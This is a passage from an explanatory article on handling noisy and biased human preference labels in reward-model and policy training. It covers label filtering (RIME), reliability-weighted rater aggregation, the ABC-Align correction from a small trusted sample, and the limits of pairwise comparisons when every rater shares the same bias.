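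With 20% of the training labels flipped, the method reduced mean squared error on a safety dataset from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best rival method. The benefit for trained policies was smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe responses to one set of adversarial prompts rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

Pan and colleagues also list an estimated noise ratio of 39% for HH-RLHF. This is the share of items flagged by Cleanlab, a program that uses a classifier's predictions to find suspicious labels. They report no manual check of the flagged items, so the figure is not a measured error rate. The 39% is out of 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of comparisons in the training set, which suggests that they labelled each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. A rejected response can still be good, so Cleanlab may flag its label even when the original comparison was right.

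Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model, trained on the dataset's helpfulness labels, reached 72.6% accuracy on helpfulness. That is higher than the limit of about 61% that would apply to any reward model if 39% of the comparisons really were random errors.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robot control that filters labels during training. It scores each label by the negative log of the probability that the current reward model gives to the recorded winner, so a higher score means that the label contradicts the model more strongly. The method keeps labels that score below a lower threshold, reverses those above an upper threshold and ignores the rest.

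The lower threshold comes from a bound on the loss of wrong labels. If every correct label has a loss of at most 0.1, the reward model gives the right winner at least a 90% chance, so a wrong label must have a loss of at least 2.35. RIME adds tolerance early in training because the robot's behaviour keeps changing. A poor reward model would reject correct labels, so Cheng and colleagues first train it to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They report clear improvements over earlier methods on six simulated tasks with randomly flipped labels.

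All three methods use patterns in the data to decide which labels to trust. If most raters overrate confident answers, correct labels that favor hesitant answers break the pattern, and these methods may discount, drop or reverse them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow the same patterns as correct labels. Errors on close pairs are also hard to find, as in the experiment with the running robot.

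### Several raters per item

When several people judge each pair, a trainer can estimate which raters are more reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* by adapting a statistical method from 1979. They assume that each pair has one true verdict, and they model each rater with a table of how likely that rater is to give each answer when the true verdict is A, B or a tie.

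The method, reliability-guided preference optimisation, alternates between two steps. It first uses the current tables to estimate the probability of each verdict. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Leaving ties aside, and with A and B equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25

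B therefore has an 80% probability of being the true winner, even though it lost the vote. The method then updates the tables, crediting the rater who chose B with 0.8 of a correct answer and each of the others with 0.2. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The method drops pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and trains the policy on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The difference can be modest, since one version of the formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.5.

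Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge.

| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO, equal votes | DPO, reliability-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
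| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Reliability estimates improved DPO by about 1 to 3 points, but on HelpSteer2 the Qwen model still ended up worse than before training. The gains were much larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had nearly collapsed on HelpSteer2 without the estimates. On that dataset, the estimates raised Llama's SimPO win rate on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it scored before training.

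Part of the benefit may come from dropping disputed pairs. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with the method. Removing the pairs on which raters were least confident raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. An improvement on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the method distinguished good raters from bad ones.

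The assumption of one true verdict can also make a consistent minority look incompetent. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer the more detailed response and three always prefer the shorter one. If the method starts from the majority's verdicts, it gives the seven a reliability of 1 and the three a reliability of 0. Because the three are always scored as wrong, their votes for short responses then count as evidence for the detailed ones. The agreement calculation leaves out the three, so it treats every pair as unanimous instead of as a 70–30 split.

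The effect is milder when the split is less extreme. If the three agree with the others on 60% of pairs, their share of the weighted vote on disputed pairs falls from 30% to about 20%. Huang and colleagues say that the true verdict is a statistical device and need not be objectively correct, but the policy still learns a single winner for each pair, whereas a distributional reward model can at least represent the split.

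### A small trusted sample

Researchers can use a few trusted labels to measure the bias in a large set of machine labels. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs that people also judged, the AI picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. Subtracting the 14-point difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 56%. If the human labels are right on average and both sets of pairs come from the same source, the corrected estimate is also right on average, even though individual human labels are noisy.

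The small human sample still limits precision. If random error in the measured difference is about 4 points, judging more pairs with the AI can't reduce it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. Each training update is

a · human + b · machine (large set) + (1 − a − b) · machine (small set)

The three terms are the average updates from human labels on the small set and from machine labels on each set. With a = 1, the machine's bias disappears, and with a = 0 and b = 1, training uses only machine labels from the large set. In general, a share 1 − a of the bias remains. With unlimited machine labels, the best choice is

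a = B² / (B² + V)

where B is the machine's bias and V is the smallest variance possible with a = 1. With a bias of 14 points and a random error of 4, a is 196/(196 + 16) = 0.92. If the bias is only 2 points, a falls to 0.2, and the typical error falls from 4 points to 1.8. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training, using the items that have both human and machine labels.

In one test, smaller reward models biased towards certain styles supplied 95% of the labels for a new reward model. The table gives the new model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. The full correction is an earlier method that keeps a = 1.

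| Machine's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, ABC-Align gained 5 points over using the trusted labels alone, even though the machine labels came from an untrained model and contained no information about preferences. Some of ABC-Align's advantage must therefore come from something other than better use of machine labels, such as steadier updates or chance.

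ABC-Align also worked with DPO, reaching 72% accuracy with 5% trusted labels, compared with 69% for the full correction. But the trusted labels were based on GPT-4's ratings, and the machine's errors were random flips, so this experiment doesn't show that people can correct a biased machine.

Any bias in the trusted labels remains after the correction. If people overrate length by 8 points and the machine overrates it by 22, ABC-Align can measure only the 14-point difference, so even a full correction leaves the 8 points they share.

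### Why comparisons cannot reveal a shared bias

Suppose each output has a true value u, and every rater adds the same bias b to it. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ([u(y₁) + b(y₁)] − [u(y₂) + b(y₂)])

Raters' choices depend only on the sum u + b. In the earlier example of length bias, B is worth 0.5 and C 0.8, but raters add 0.4 to B because it is long, so B wins 52% of comparisons. If raters instead truly value the extra length, so that B is worth 0.9, B also wins 52%. Every other comparison has the same probabilities in both cases, so a training method that uses only comparisons has to treat the two cases alike, even though the policy should favour C in the first and B in the second.

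Collecting more comparisons, repeating questions or recording who answered doesn't help, because every rater has the same preference for length, b. Without evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a checkable fact or the outcome of following the advice, a method can remove this preference only by assuming that length has no value.
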